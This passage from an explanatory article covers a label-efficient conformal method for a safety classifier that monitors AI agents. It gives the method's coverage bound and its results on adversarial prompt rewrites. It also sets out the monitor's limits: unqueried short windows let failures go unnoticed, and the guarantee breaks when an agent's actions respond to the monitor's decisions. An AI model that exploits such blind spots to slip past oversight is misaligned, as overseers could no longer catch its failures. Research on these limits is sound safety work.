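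The coverage guarantee follows from this reward. The full set always earns β, so the best fixed threshold earns at least that much on average. No set earns more than 1 for covering or anything for missing, so coverage is at least as high as the method's average reward. With M possible thresholds, this gives

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(log M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where requests for the answer count as misses. For 32 thresholds and 8,000 rounds, the bound is 24 percentage points below β. Guaranteeing 99% coverage would take at least 105 million rounds, even with β at 1, where the reward no longer favours smaller sets.

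The method performed much better in practice than its bound guarantees. Skalse and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on adversarial rewrites. On the rewrites, with β at 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the method's sets covered the true class in 72% of rounds and contained three classes on average. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, reached the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets. The difference was modest, given that the new method received only about 5% of the labels.

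The theorem does not cover individual windows. At a 5% query rate, a stretch of 20 rounds has a 36% chance of containing no query, so a short failure can easily go unnoticed. Daniely and colleagues rely on the same difficulty in their impossibility result for regret on every window. Skalse and colleagues also prove that using past observations to choose when to query cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

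The theorem also assumes that the whole data stream is fixed before the method starts. The stream can be designed with full knowledge of the classifier and the algorithm, but it cannot respond to the monitor's decisions. An agent's next action usually depends on whether its last one went through, so the theorem does not apply to the company's monitor without further work.
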